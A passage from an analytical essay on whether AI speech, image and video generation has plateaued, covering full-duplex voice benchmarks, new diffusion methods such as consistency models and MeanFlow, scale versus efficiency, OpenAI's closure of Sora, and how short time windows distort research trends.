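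Evidence on less common languages and accents is thin. The foreign phrases in RW-Voice-EQ are all in major languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian and Japanese). An expressive speech collection for Luxembourgish, *LuxEmo* (2026), appeared only this year. Lavan and colleagues had to choose speakers whose accents ElevenLabs offered, so they used British, American, Australian and Indian speakers. They rejected the product's single setting for all of Africa as too general. The near-perfect results for clones therefore apply to a narrow group of speakers.

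### Listening while speaking

Most voice assistants have worked as a cascade, in which one program waits for silence and transcribes what the user said, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesiser reads it out. But people pause in the middle of a sentence, say "mm-hm" while the other person talks, and interrupt. A full-duplex system listens while it speaks. *An LLM Is All You Need* describes one in which the model decides every 80 milliseconds whether to say the next word, pause, stop or stay silent. Each decision has to be ready within that time, or the delays accumulate.

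Full-Duplex-Bench, the best-known test of these skills, began with 727 clips that cover pauses, short acknowledgements, turn-taking and interruptions. *DiffuPlex* (2026) reports that the next version has 498 clips of overlapping sound, including 100 in which the user talks to someone else. A high response rate can hide long delays. *D2* (2026) reports that the BayLing-Duplex system answered 100% of interruptions but took 5.19 seconds to do so.

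*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial services (GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) with open full-duplex models (Moshi, PersonaPlex and Freeze-Omni) on the same recorded user speech. The table gives the percentage of items each system passed.

| System | Waits through a pause | Replies on time | Handles interruption | All timing tests | Spoken tasks | Recall in long conversations |
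|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 77 | 97 | 93 | 86 | 68 | 85 |
| GPT-Realtime | 87 | 93 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 46 | 96 | 100 | 77 | 72 | 88 |
| PersonaPlex | 75 | 18 | 93 | 68 | 18 | 30 |
| Moshi | 29 | 4 | 36 | 41 | 6 | 14 |
| Freeze-Omni | 50 | 97 | 73 | 57 | 8 | 35 |
| Cascade | 0 | 100 | 23 | 49 | 76 | 75 |

The cascade gave the best answers to the spoken tasks but talked through every pause, so a good language model doesn't by itself make a good conversational partner. *DuplexOmni* (2026) also suggests this, since replacing its language model with a weaker one lowered its interaction score only from 72.6% to 72.1%.

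GPT-Live's lead in timing comes partly from a slow connection. Its sound reached the test computer about 1.5 seconds late, and the pauses in the test also lasted 1.5 seconds. If the model started talking during a pause, its words usually arrived after the pause had ended, and the test counted that as waiting. When timed by the server's clock, GPT-Live spoke in 28 of 30 pauses, and its timing score fell from 86% to 56%. The other commercial services don't report when their speech begins, so nobody can make the same correction for them. Some early starts are normal, since people typically begin to reply 151 milliseconds before the other person stops, according to a figure that He and colleagues take from another benchmark, TurnBench.

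Recognising the end of a speaker's turn is hard even for specialised software. *TurnBench* (2026) tested 14 systems. The best one, which predicts when each person will speak, found 84.5% of turn endings, with a typical delay of 368 milliseconds.

Conversation also requires the voice to adapt. In InteractionBench, only the Gemini model usually whispered when asked to, doing so in eight cases out of ten. When users whispered, for example because a baby was asleep, the seven systems lowered their voices in 2 of 35 replies. None corrected a grammatical error while the user was still speaking, even with a full second to react.

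These results come from tests of 10 to 30 items each, with synthetic English voices and no background noise. Real conditions are probably harder. *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 interruptions and found that three open models sometimes failed to respond, especially with noise or frequent disruptions. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) found that systems behaved differently in English and Japanese. The commercial services also change quickly. Google introduced Gemini 3.8 Live in September 2026, according to the references in *Realtime-Bench* (2026), so the table no longer shows Google's newest version.

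The table nevertheless shows progress. PersonaPlex (2026), a further-trained version of Moshi (2024), waits through 75% of pauses, up from 29%, and handles 93% of interruptions, up from 36%. PersonaPlex received instructions and Moshi did not, which could explain part of the gain, but open conversational models have not reached a plateau.

### Which dimensions have levelled off

The realism of generated speech has levelled off for short sentences in well-recorded English. In 2017, Tacotron 2 nearly matched real recordings of one professional voice, and by 2024 clones of ordinary speakers had matched real recordings too. Generated speech may still improve, but single-sentence tests can't detect further gains.

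The ability to keep one voice steady may also have levelled off, well short of the top of the scale. OpenAI's TTS-1, released in 2023, still ranked in the top five for this ability in RW-Voice-EQ, scoring 3.46 against the leaders' 3.53. If OpenAI hasn't changed the model since, newer systems have improved on its score by only 0.07 in about three years. This doesn't show that cloning has stopped improving, because keeping to one built-in voice is easier than copying a stranger's.

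Prompt accuracy depends on what the user asks for. Reading ordinary words correctly is nearly a solved problem, since a speech recogniser made no more errors on VALL-E 2's speech than on real recordings. Following instructions about emotion is further from being solved. The newest Gemini speech model leads in both acting and expression, which suggests continuing progress, but measuring the rate of improvement would also require scores for the older systems.

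Speech models now stay reliable over far longer passages than WaveNet, which could use only the previous quarter-second of audio, but listeners still notice faults in long readings. No common test covers enough years to show whether the gains are shrinking.

The computation needed to generate speech has kept falling. WaveNet needed at least 16,000 network evaluations in sequence for a second of speech, VALL-E needs about 75 plus a few more to fill in detail, and a model that uses Mimi can advance one second in 12.5 steps. The newer networks are larger, so computation has fallen by less than these counts have. The person whose voice a system copies now has to provide only three seconds of speech, about 30,000 times less than the 24.6 hours used for Tacotron 2.

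Researchers also kept developing new methods after naturalness scores had flattened. SoundStream, AudioLM and VALL-E appeared between 2021 and 2023, followed by full-duplex models. These methods hardly changed the opinion score for a single sentence, because their main contributions were in copying a voice from a short sample and holding a live conversation, which that score doesn't measure.

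## New ideas or more computing: what has driven the gains

Generated speech, pictures and videos could all have improved mainly because of higher spending, even if research had stalled. To test that explanation, we need to know what was new in the methods since 2021 and how much more a given amount of computing can now achieve.

### Two arguments that research has slowed

In 2022, soon after DALL·E 2 appeared, a doctoral student in machine-learning systems argued that AI research was slowing down despite a run of spectacular results. Wealthy companies had spent three years applying very large models to new problems, from pictures to protein shapes, but the student traced their success to advances from 2018 or earlier. These included the transformer, which uses graphics chips efficiently, and pipeline parallelism, which splits a model too big for one chip across several. They also included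 self-supervised learning, which trains a network on tasks built from raw data, such as guessing hidden words in a sentence, so nobody has to write labels.

The student expected this growth to end for lack of money. The largest training runs already cost about ten million dollars, chips no longer doubled in speed every two years, and companies were near the limit of what they would spend on services that earned nothing. Models had grown about a thousandfold in four years and couldn't do so again. The student predicted that progress would continue in neglected applications and slow in the most studied ones.

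*The Turning Point in Image Generation*, by Haofan Wang, is almost as pessimistic but starts from nearly the opposite premise. Wang sees no sign that scaling has stopped improving models, but thinks researchers are running out of tasks. They used to build separate add-ons for Stable Diffusion, such as ControlNet, which let users fix the outline or pose of a figure, and IP-Adapter, which let them supply a reference picture. Nano Banana, released in August 2025, did much of this work in a single model. Wang imagines a student who began a doctorate in 2021 and finds most of their work obsolete by graduation. If more data and computing steadily improve a simple transformer, making better pictures starts to look like engineering. Wang also cites Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, who said in 2025 that model architectures had stagnated.

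### What the replies get right

Critics of the student's 2022 argument said that it redefined progress. Most people use the word to mean the arrival of much more powerful systems, and the student didn't deny that such systems were arriving. The student agreed that the claim was about innovation in research, which is reasonable to measure but a poor guide to how good the next models will be.

One critic replied that if a few old ideas had produced so much improvement, a single new one might produce several more years of it. The student's evidence makes another fundamental advance look less likely, but it also suggests that further progress requires fewer of them. Others thought new ideas were scarce because transformers worked so well on almost every kind of data that researchers had little reason to try anything else, leaving many techniques unexplored. Another reply suggested training on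 large amounts of video next, which developers later did. A further objection was that three years is too short a period to judge.

Wang's essay has a different weak point. Researchers can stop studying a task before anyone has solved it. GPT-Image-2.5 met every requirement in only a third of the GenOlympiad tasks, even when a language model rewrote the prompts. Wang also names some unfinished tasks. Users can rarely control how strong an edit should be, for example, and designers want pictures in separate layers that they can move around. Replacing a dozen special-purpose tools with one model is also hardly a sign of stagnation. It leaves academic researchers with less to publish, and many can no longer work on the models because they have grown so large, but the models can improve just as fast.

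### The budget limit of 2022

Spending since 2022 contradicts much of the student's prediction about money. According to the news article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI's video generator Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day before the company decided to close it. Ten days of such losses come to about ten million dollars, the student's estimate of the cost of the largest training runs. An operating loss isn't a training budget, but a company near its limit at ten million dollars could not have sustained that loss for long.

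Image generators have grown as well. ICLR Blogposts gives the size of Stable Diffusion 2.1, from December 2022, as 1.29 billion parameters, including the network that processes the prompt. Qwen-Image, from August 2025, has 28.85 billion, about 22 times as many. This is far short of another thousandfold increase, so the narrower claim about model size has held up for open image generators. However, the computing needed for training depends on the number of pictures used as well as the number of parameters.

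### A test for new principles

In borderline cases, we count a later method as fundamental research if it meets two conditions. It must change what the network learns to predict, or how a program turns predictions into a picture, in a way that enlarging the older model would not reproduce. It must also be the first published method to make that change.

The rule must also apply to work from 2021. Latent diffusion doesn't meet it, because Rombach and colleagues combined an autoencoder with a diffusion model, and both already existed. The first DALL·E doesn't meet it either, since it was mainly a much larger transformer trained on far more captioned pictures. Classifier-free guidance does meet it, because computing two predictions and exaggerating the difference between them was a new way of generating a picture.

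#### Diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer learns to predict noise, like any other diffusion model, but it uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. It cuts the noisy latent picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the sequence through a stack of similar blocks. In the original design, the model uses the step number and the picture's category to rescale and shift the numbers inside each block.

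Developers can enlarge such a model by stacking more blocks. ICLR Blogposts reports that simply making U-Nets bigger had begun to work less well at about 2.6 billion parameters. The change of network therefore mattered a great deal for scaling, but it still fails the test because it combines two known parts.

#### Flow matching

Flow matching, from 2022, draws a straight line between a picture and noise, and the network learns the direction of travel:

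x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·noise

velocity = noise − x_0

Here t runs from 0 (the picture) to 1 (pure noise). For a bright pixel with x_0 = 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting this velocity from the noise value recovers the original pixel, since −0.4 − (−1.2) = 0.8.

When generating a picture, the network has no single target, so it predicts the average velocity over all the pictures that fit the noisy input. We can calculate the velocity from the noisy pixel, the value of t and the predicted noise. So with ordinary random noise, flow matching and diffusion train the network to predict equivalent quantities. Flow matching has a simpler formula and also allows starting points other than random noise. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux both use a version of it. It is a borderline case, closer to a useful reformulation than to a new principle.

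#### Representation alignment

A diffusion model has to learn what objects look like while it learns to remove noise. Representation alignment helps it by using a second network that has already learned to describe the contents of pictures. The second network receives the clean picture and the diffusion model receives the noisy one. Training adjusts the diffusion model so that its internal numbers resemble the second network's. The second network is discarded after training.

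Representation alignment is not a new principle either, since researchers had taught networks to copy each other's internal features long before. But it is good evidence against the claim that scale explains everything. In the common test by Yang and colleagues, SiT, REPA and REPA-E all have about 675 million parameters and need at most 500 network evaluations per picture. The two newer models, REPA and REPA-E, use representation alignment. The steep improvement from SiT to REPA-E therefore came without a larger generator, although the method does rely on the computing that others used to train the network whose features the generator copies.

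#### Consistency models

Generating a picture in one step is hard because the starting noise contains no information about the picture, so the step heads for the average of all possible pictures. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be bright (0.8) or dark (−0.8), and generation starts from a noise value of 0.1. The average of the possible pixels is 0, so the correct velocity at the start is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. One full step subtracts that velocity and gives 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, a grey that never occurs in the data.

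With many small steps, the model revises its prediction as it goes. The exact path starts at 0.1, dips to 0.07 halfway, climbs to 0.25 by the three-quarter mark and ends at 0.8. A larger network would still need these steps, because 0.1 is already the correct prediction at the start for what the network is trained to predict, which is not where the path ends.

Consistency models, from 2023, take any point on the path, along with its noise level, and output the finished pixel. Training requires the output to equal the input when no noise is left, and the outputs for neighbouring points on the same path to agree. The first requirement fixes the answer at 0.8 at the end of our path, and the second carries that answer back through 0.25 and 0.07 to 0.1. The trained network can turn noise into a picture in one evaluation. Researchers had already trained models to imitate several small steps with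 one larger step, but the agreement requirement was new, and consistency models pass the test.

#### MeanFlow

MeanFlow, from 2025, learns the average velocity over a stretch of the path. On a path from a starting noise value of 0.1 to the correct pixel value of 0.8, that average is (0.1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0) = −0.7. Subtracting it from the noise gives 0.1 − (−0.7) = 0.8, so the model reaches the correct value in one step.

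Following the whole path for every training example would be slow. MeanFlow avoids this with some calculus. Let u be the average velocity between times r and t, and v the velocity at t. The distance covered is (t − r)·u, and its rate of change is v. Working out that rate of change and rearranging gives

u = v − (t − r)·(rate of change of u along the path)

The training program can calculate the right-hand side at a single point, using the network's current estimate of u. MeanFlow passes the test less clearly, because consistency models had already shown that a network can learn to go from noise to a finished sample in one step.

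#### Drifting models

Drifting models, introduced in 2026, make the repeated corrections during training instead of during generation. The generator turns noise into a batch of pictures in one pass. For each picture, the program calculates a correction that pulls it towards similar real pictures and pushes it away from similar generated ones.

Suppose one generated value is 0.2. The real values near it average 0.5, and the generated values near it average 0.3. The correction is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so training moves the output towards 0.4. Once the generated pictures have the same distribution as the real ones, the two averages match and the correction is zero.

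Drifting looks very different from diffusion, but it is debatable whether it counts as a new idea. Yang and colleagues list it among the generators that learn by comparing whole batches of generated and real samples, a type of generator that dates from about 2015.

#### The count

| Method | Year | What changed | New principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | 2021 | Diffusion runs in a compressed space | No |
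| Classifier-free guidance | 2021 | The program exaggerates the effect of the prompt | Yes |
| Diffusion transformer | 2022 | A transformer replaces the U-Net | No |
| Flow matching | 2022 | The network predicts velocity | Borderline |
| Consistency models | 2023 | The network predicts the end of the path | Yes |
| Representation alignment | 2025 | A tutor network guides training | No |
| MeanFlow | 2025 | The network predicts average velocity | Yes, narrowly |
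| Drifting models | 2026 | Corrections move into training | Debatable |

By this rule, new principles have continued to appear since 2021. We can't calculate a rate from the table, because it lists only methods that are already well known and its later period is longer. Many more people also work in the field now, so each researcher may well be contributing less. Under a stricter rule, consistency models might be the only later entry that counts.

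Among the entries that pass, or might pass, guidance made pictures better, while consistency models, MeanFlow and drifting mainly reduce the computing needed to make them. This gain is easy to miss if you judge progress only by how the best picture looks.

### From 200 network evaluations to one

Yang and colleagues report a large reduction in the computing needed to generate a picture. They started with JiT-L, a 459-million-parameter model that works directly on pixels. It normally takes 50 steps, with two evaluations per step for accuracy, and guidance doubles that, so each picture needs 50 × 2 × 2 = 200 evaluations. At this setting its FID is 2.59. When they ran it for a single step without further training, its FID was 291.59 and the pictures made no sense.

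They then trained it with their Fréchet method, which pulls the statistics of generated pictures towards those of real ones. The new version needed one evaluation and had an FID of 0.85. The table shows the results for different feature networks as training targets.

| Version of JiT-L | Network evaluations | FID | Six-space ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 2.59 | 10.73 |
| Original, run for one step | 1 | 291.59 | 214.75 |
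| Trained on Inception | 1 | 0.77 | 12.86 |
| Trained on MAE | 1 | 6.52 | 9.30 |
| Trained on SigLIP2 | 1 | 5.10 | 9.04 |
| Trained on SigLIP2 and MAE | 1 | 4.67 | 3.83 |
| Trained on SigLIP2, MAE and Inception | 1 | 0.85 | 3.29 |

The fall from 2.59 to 0.85 exaggerates the gain in quality, because the training targets included Inception, the network that FID uses. When training left out Inception, the one-step versions scored between 4.67 and 6.52, worse than the original. The six-space ratio also exaggerates the gain, though less, because it includes the networks used in training. Human votes are more convincing. JiT was one of the three families in the preference test, where people preferred the one-step pictures to those from a slow original, but still preferred real photographs to pictures from the best generator.

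The experiment also covers only small pictures in 1,000 fixed categories. Yang and colleagues tried the harder case of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which draws from written prompts, and cut its evaluations by a factor of 56. The pictures still showed recognisable content from the prompt, but took on the stylised look of the reference pictures. These results fall well short of showing that a commercial generator could switch to one step without loss.

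A cleaner comparison uses models not trained on FID. The largest version of improved MeanFlow generates an image in one evaluation, with an FID of 1.82 and a six-space ratio of 8.39. SiT, an older and slightly larger model, needs 500 evaluations to reach about the same quality, with an FID of 2.12 and a ratio of 8.44. A drifting model had a better FID of 1.53 but a worse ratio of 10.92.

The running average in the Fréchet method is itself an idea that reduces the computing needed. Earlier researchers trained generators on this kind of distance without a running average, but couldn't make the training work at scale. Yang and colleagues admit that processing 100,000 pictures at once, about a hundred times their own batch size, would probably remove the difficulty.

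### Separating scale from efficiency

More computing and better methods can have exactly the same effect on the output. Suppose a model's error follows the scaling law

error = a·C^(−b)

where C is the computing used in training and a and b are constants. With b = 0.05, ten times the computing cuts the error by 11%. A better method that needs only a tenth of the computing for a given error also cuts the error by 11% on the old budget. Someone who sees only the finished pictures can't tell the difference.

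Diffusion transformers improve predictably with scale. Stable Diffusion 3's developers ran what ICLR Blogposts calls the first comprehensive scaling study of text-to-image diffusion transformers. Larger models had lower error on images held back from training, and models with lower error tended to get better ratings from people. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) attributes simple abilities in the first Sora, such as keeping track of an object while it is hidden, to more computing in training. Scaling studies hold the method fixed, so they show that more computing helps but not how much of the improvement since 2021 came from it.

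Training times and costs provide some evidence on efficiency. ICLR Blogposts reports that Stable Cascade, from early 2024, took 24,602 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 200,000 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stable Cascade's main innovation was a much more compact latent space. PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer from October 2023, cost $28,400 to train. That was 0.91% of the cost of RAPHAEL, an earlier text-to-image model, which implies that RAPHAEL cost about $3.1 million.

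The PixArt-α figure needs some care. The generator has only 0.61 billion parameters, but it uses T5, a ready-made language model with 4.76 billion, to process prompts. The cost of training the generator wouldn't include what Google had already spent on T5. PixArt-α's developers also aimed for near-commercial quality, which is a less exact target than a particular score on one test.

Comparisons on ImageNet are better controlled, but the measured speedup depends on the target score chosen. REG, a method related to representation alignment, trained 63 times faster than SiT. If the slower model has nearly stopped improving, a slightly stricter target can add weeks to its training time and almost nothing to the faster model's. The 63-fold figure therefore applies to one target and one pair of methods, and we shouldn't expect the same saving elsewhere.

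Efficiency also affects how much computing it takes to run a model. SANA, an Nvidia model from January 2025, can generate a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture in under a second on a laptop graphics chip with 16 GB of memory. Its generator has 0.59 billion parameters, fewer than Stable Diffusion 2.1's 0.87 billion. SANA compresses pictures more heavily, takes fewer steps, and uses a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the number of patches rather than the square of that number.

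This evidence doesn't give a yearly rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency for image or video generators. To estimate how quickly the computing needed for a given score falls, researchers would need to know how much computing was used to train many models from different years, all scored on a test that isn't saturated. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish how much computing they use for training, and scores for video cover even fewer years than scores for images.

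The available evidence shows that scale does not explain all of the gains. On ImageNet, quality rose at a fixed model size, and models needed fewer evaluations to reach about the same quality. For images generated from text prompts, it is unclear how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new ideas. Qwen-Image did far better than Stable Diffusion 2.1 on GenEval 2, but it had 22 times as many parameters, a different kind of network, a stronger language model and different training data. I expect all four differences helped, but none of the published comparisons covered here measures how much each contributed.

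### Why OpenAI closed Sora

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, less than six months after launching the app. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives closing dates of 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the service that let other companies' software use the model. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that ChatGPT wouldn't offer video generation either. Disney, which had agreed to license its characters for Sora, said it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business" (Associated Press, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app*, 2026).

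OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora mainly because computing was in short supply. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies were short of it, and that Sora used a lot. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says that OpenAI had already moved Sora's share of computing to a new model for coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed another video model, to work inside ChatGPT, but the company judged the training too expensive.

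The Sora app had also lost users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the number reached about a million and then fell to around 500,000. With 500,000 users, a loss of a million dollars a day is $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, three times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. The Decoder also mentions copyright problems and worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage its brand.

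OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar account in an interview reported in Business Today's *'I felt terrible,' said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026), saying the company needed to concentrate its computing on the next generation of automated researchers and companies. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* quotes him comparing Sora's closure to the period around GPT-3, when OpenAI closed projects that were "working well", including robotics. Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, reports another motive, that Altman didn't want to add the addictive features that would have made the app profitable. That explanation makes the company look good and is hard to check. Almost every account mentions the shortage of computing.

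When a company pulls back from a product, it shows that the product earned less than it cost, or less than the same chips could earn elsewhere. This can happen while quality is still rising, because a model can get better every month and still lose money on each clip. A model can also be very profitable without ever improving.

Sora's case suggests that video generation had not reached a technical plateau. When OpenAI decided to leave the field, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video leaderboard, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. A few months earlier, Wang's essay had named Sora 2 one of the year's most impressive products. Other companies had kept improving their models, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to give up. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the Sora team would continue researching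 how to simulate the world, with robotics as the goal (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*).

The decision could still slow technical progress. The Decoder reports that OpenAI cancelled its training runs for new video models, so one of the best-funded developers will stop contributing new results. This is close to the doctoral student's 2022 prediction that companies would lose patience with models that earned nothing, though the student expected a limit for the whole field and so far it has applied to one company's video product. If several other developers made the same choice, video quality could level off for lack of money even while researchers still had plenty of new ideas. Cheaper generation would make that less likely, since a service that loses $2 per user per day might survive if each clip needed a tenth of the computing.

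## Judging a research trend over two years and over ten

The plateau argument also holds only if a few years are enough to show a trend. Only about five years have passed since the 2021 leap, and the best comparison of image realism starts in 2024. Over periods this short, the apparent trend can depend on the month the data begin. The clearest examples come from language models, because researchers have tracked them more closely than image, video or voice generators.

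### How the starting date changes the rate

METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, rates language models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the leading models' horizon, for three starting years and two sets of tasks. The last column converts the revised figures into yearly growth.

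| Starting year | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The choice of starting year makes a large difference to forecasts. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that language models could do a month of software work by the end of 2027 if the recent trend continues, or by the end of 2029 if progress follows the long-run trend.

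Changing the tasks also changed the rate. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper, although the models were the same. METR's margin of error for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and it gives no margin for the rate since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points. The faster pace has lasted so far, since *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 in data that run to April 2026.

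A long window reduces noise but can also hide a real change. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who works at METR notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within a month, the forecaster's own predictions about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how the price of a completed task has changed for language models of constant quality. It fits a trend to overlapping blocks of months and joins the results, but the direction of the trend depends on the length of the blocks. The price more than doubles each year with 7-month blocks and falls by 38% a year with 13-month blocks.

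Zhu concludes that the data can't distinguish a rise from a fall, so these results don't show that prices rose and then fell. Both margins of error include zero: the apparent rise could be a 15% fall, and the apparent fall could be an 86% rise. The method needs a full block of data before it can produce its first result, so the 7-month version covers September 2025 to July 2026 and the 13-month version only March to July 2026. The 13-month version's yearly rate is therefore extrapolated from four months of change. Zhu has also withdrawn an earlier result on this price.

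The price per token (roughly, per word) is easier to measure. At constant quality it fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but the whole fall came in 2025, so data from 2026 alone would show a plateau. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when new models joined the price data. The rate drops to 35% a year if the window starts one month later and rises to 52% if it ends one month later, but it rises only because Zhu took the August 2026 prices from a different source. Among 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

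Zhu leaves out image, audio and video generation, and METR doesn't test it, so none of these rates applies to generated media. But image and video generators also improve in steps, when a company releases a new model, so a window that closes the week before a release will make progress look slower than one that closes the week after.

### Why a slowdown is harder to detect than progress

To detect progress, we compare two measurements. To detect a slowdown we need at least three, because we have to compare one gain with another:

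change in the yearly gain = (third − second) − (second − first) = third − 2 × second + first

Say each yearly score has a random error of about 3 points. Comparing one year's gain with the next takes three scores and counts the middle one twice, so the error in the difference is 3 × √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 7.3 points. If the true yearly gain fell from 10 points to 5, two years of data could easily fail to show the drop.

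Twelve yearly scores would be enough to show whether progress had slowed. We could fit one line to the first six and another to the last six, and the difference between their slopes would have an error of only about 1 point a year. A drop from 10 points a year to 5 would then be obvious.

Better measurement can partly replace a longer wait. With an error of 0.5 points instead of 3, two years would be enough to detect the same drop. More judges and more prompts reduce a test's error, but they can't remove the chance variation in which companies release models in which year.

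### S-curves and the bend that noise hides

Many technologies improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The usual formula for such an S-curve is the logistic:

growth per year = r × q × (1 − q/K)

Here q is the current quality, K is the ceiling, and r is the initial proportional growth rate. Dividing by q gives the current proportional growth rate, r × (1 − q/K). This rate is 95% of r when quality is at 5% of the ceiling, and falls to half of r when quality is at half the ceiling.

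The table follows a score that starts at 1, has a ceiling of 100, and would double every year if there were no ceiling.

| Year | Score | Gain over the previous year, in points | Gain in per cent | Score with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 96% | 4 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 6.4 | 86% | 16 |
| 6 | 39.3 | 14.8 | 61% | 64 |
| 8 | 72.1 | 15.7 | 28% | 256 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 7.4 | 9% | 1,024 |

After two years, the score is only 3% lower than it would be without the ceiling. If measurements are off by 10%, nobody could tell this curve from endless doubling until about the fourth year. Data from a short early period therefore can't show whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

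The verdict again depends on the scale: growth slows from the first year in percentage terms, but speeds up until the seventh in points.

A single method can level off while its field keeps improving. For example, an old method might be stuck at 95 points while a new one starts at 1 point, doubles every year while it is small, and has a ceiling of 1,000. The new method needs nearly seven years to overtake the old one, and until then a chart of the best available output is flat. If each new method overtakes its predecessor before the predecessor levels off, the chart keeps rising, even though every method eventually levels off.

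This possibility weakens any argument from a plateau of two or three years, but it doesn't guarantee that another method is coming. A pause between two S-curves looks the same as the end of the final one to anyone who sees only the best output. To tell them apart, we have to check how fast methods that still trail the best one are improving.

### Why recent papers look minor

The idea behind diffusion models dates from 2015, but the models only became competitive in 2020 and reached the public in 2022. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, writes that nobody expected diffusion models to take over after June 2020, and that nobody had since tried to explain why people should have expected it. Gwern also recalls that many researchers first dismissed the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as disappointing. Half a year later, the paper had won a best-paper award.

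Such delays make recent research look weaker than it is. Imagine a field that publishes exactly six important ideas every year. One of them takes two years to prove its worth, another three, and so on up to seven. Someone who counts the recognised ideas at the end of 2026 would get this result:

| Year of publication | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
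| Important ideas published | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recognised by the end of 2026 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The supply of ideas is constant, but the number counted as breakthroughs falls steadily to zero. Any list of breakthroughs since 2021 has this bias, including a list of new principles in image generation.

A fair comparison would judge papers at the same age. When diffusion was three years old, it still made worse images than GANs. About a year after MeanFlow appeared, an improved version roughly matched an older model's quality while using one network evaluation instead of 500. I chose these two examples knowing how both turned out, so they don't prove that ideas now spread faster. Researchers could make the comparison properly by asking experts to rate every year's papers three years after publication, using only what was known by then.

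The delay can explain an empty record only for a limited time. In the imaginary field, all the important ideas of 2021 would be visible by the end of 2028. If a real field's record were still empty by then, the simplest explanation would be that it had produced few important ideas.

### What a century of research data can tell a young field

Studies of research as a whole cover much longer periods and suggest that progress takes more and more effort. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the American economy halves about every 13 years. At that rate, it falls 10% over two years and 41% over ten. Detecting the two-year change would require measuring research productivity to within a few per cent, which nobody can do for image generation.

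Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked for a decline in about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They assumed that people who build on a disruptive work stop citing what came before it. Their index for each work is

(a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later works that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. With 30, 10 and 10 such works, the index is 20/50, or 0.4. A score of 1 means the work completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means that everyone who cites it also cites them. For papers, the average fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

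In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) attribute the reported decline to the many works that the database lists with no references, usually because their records are incomplete. Such a work has b and c both equal to zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. These works make up a larger share of the older entries, so the average score falls as the records improve. Park's team replied that a significant decline remains after removing the faulty entries, so the argument is now mainly about the size of the decline.

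Neither study gives a rate for generative media. Both average over many fields, most of them old, while image generation has attracted many new researchers and much more money since 2021. A young field can also adopt ideas developed elsewhere, as image generators did with the transformer. But Bloom and colleagues' method still applies. To judge whether ideas are getting harder to find, we need to count the people looking for them.

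The disruption index is less useful for the years since 2021. Its standard version counts citations from the five years after publication, so papers from 2022 won't have complete scores until the end of 2027. The dispute over the records is more useful because it shows how a change in the data can look like a trend in research. Zhu's August prices and METR's revised tasks had the same effect on a smaller scale.

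### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

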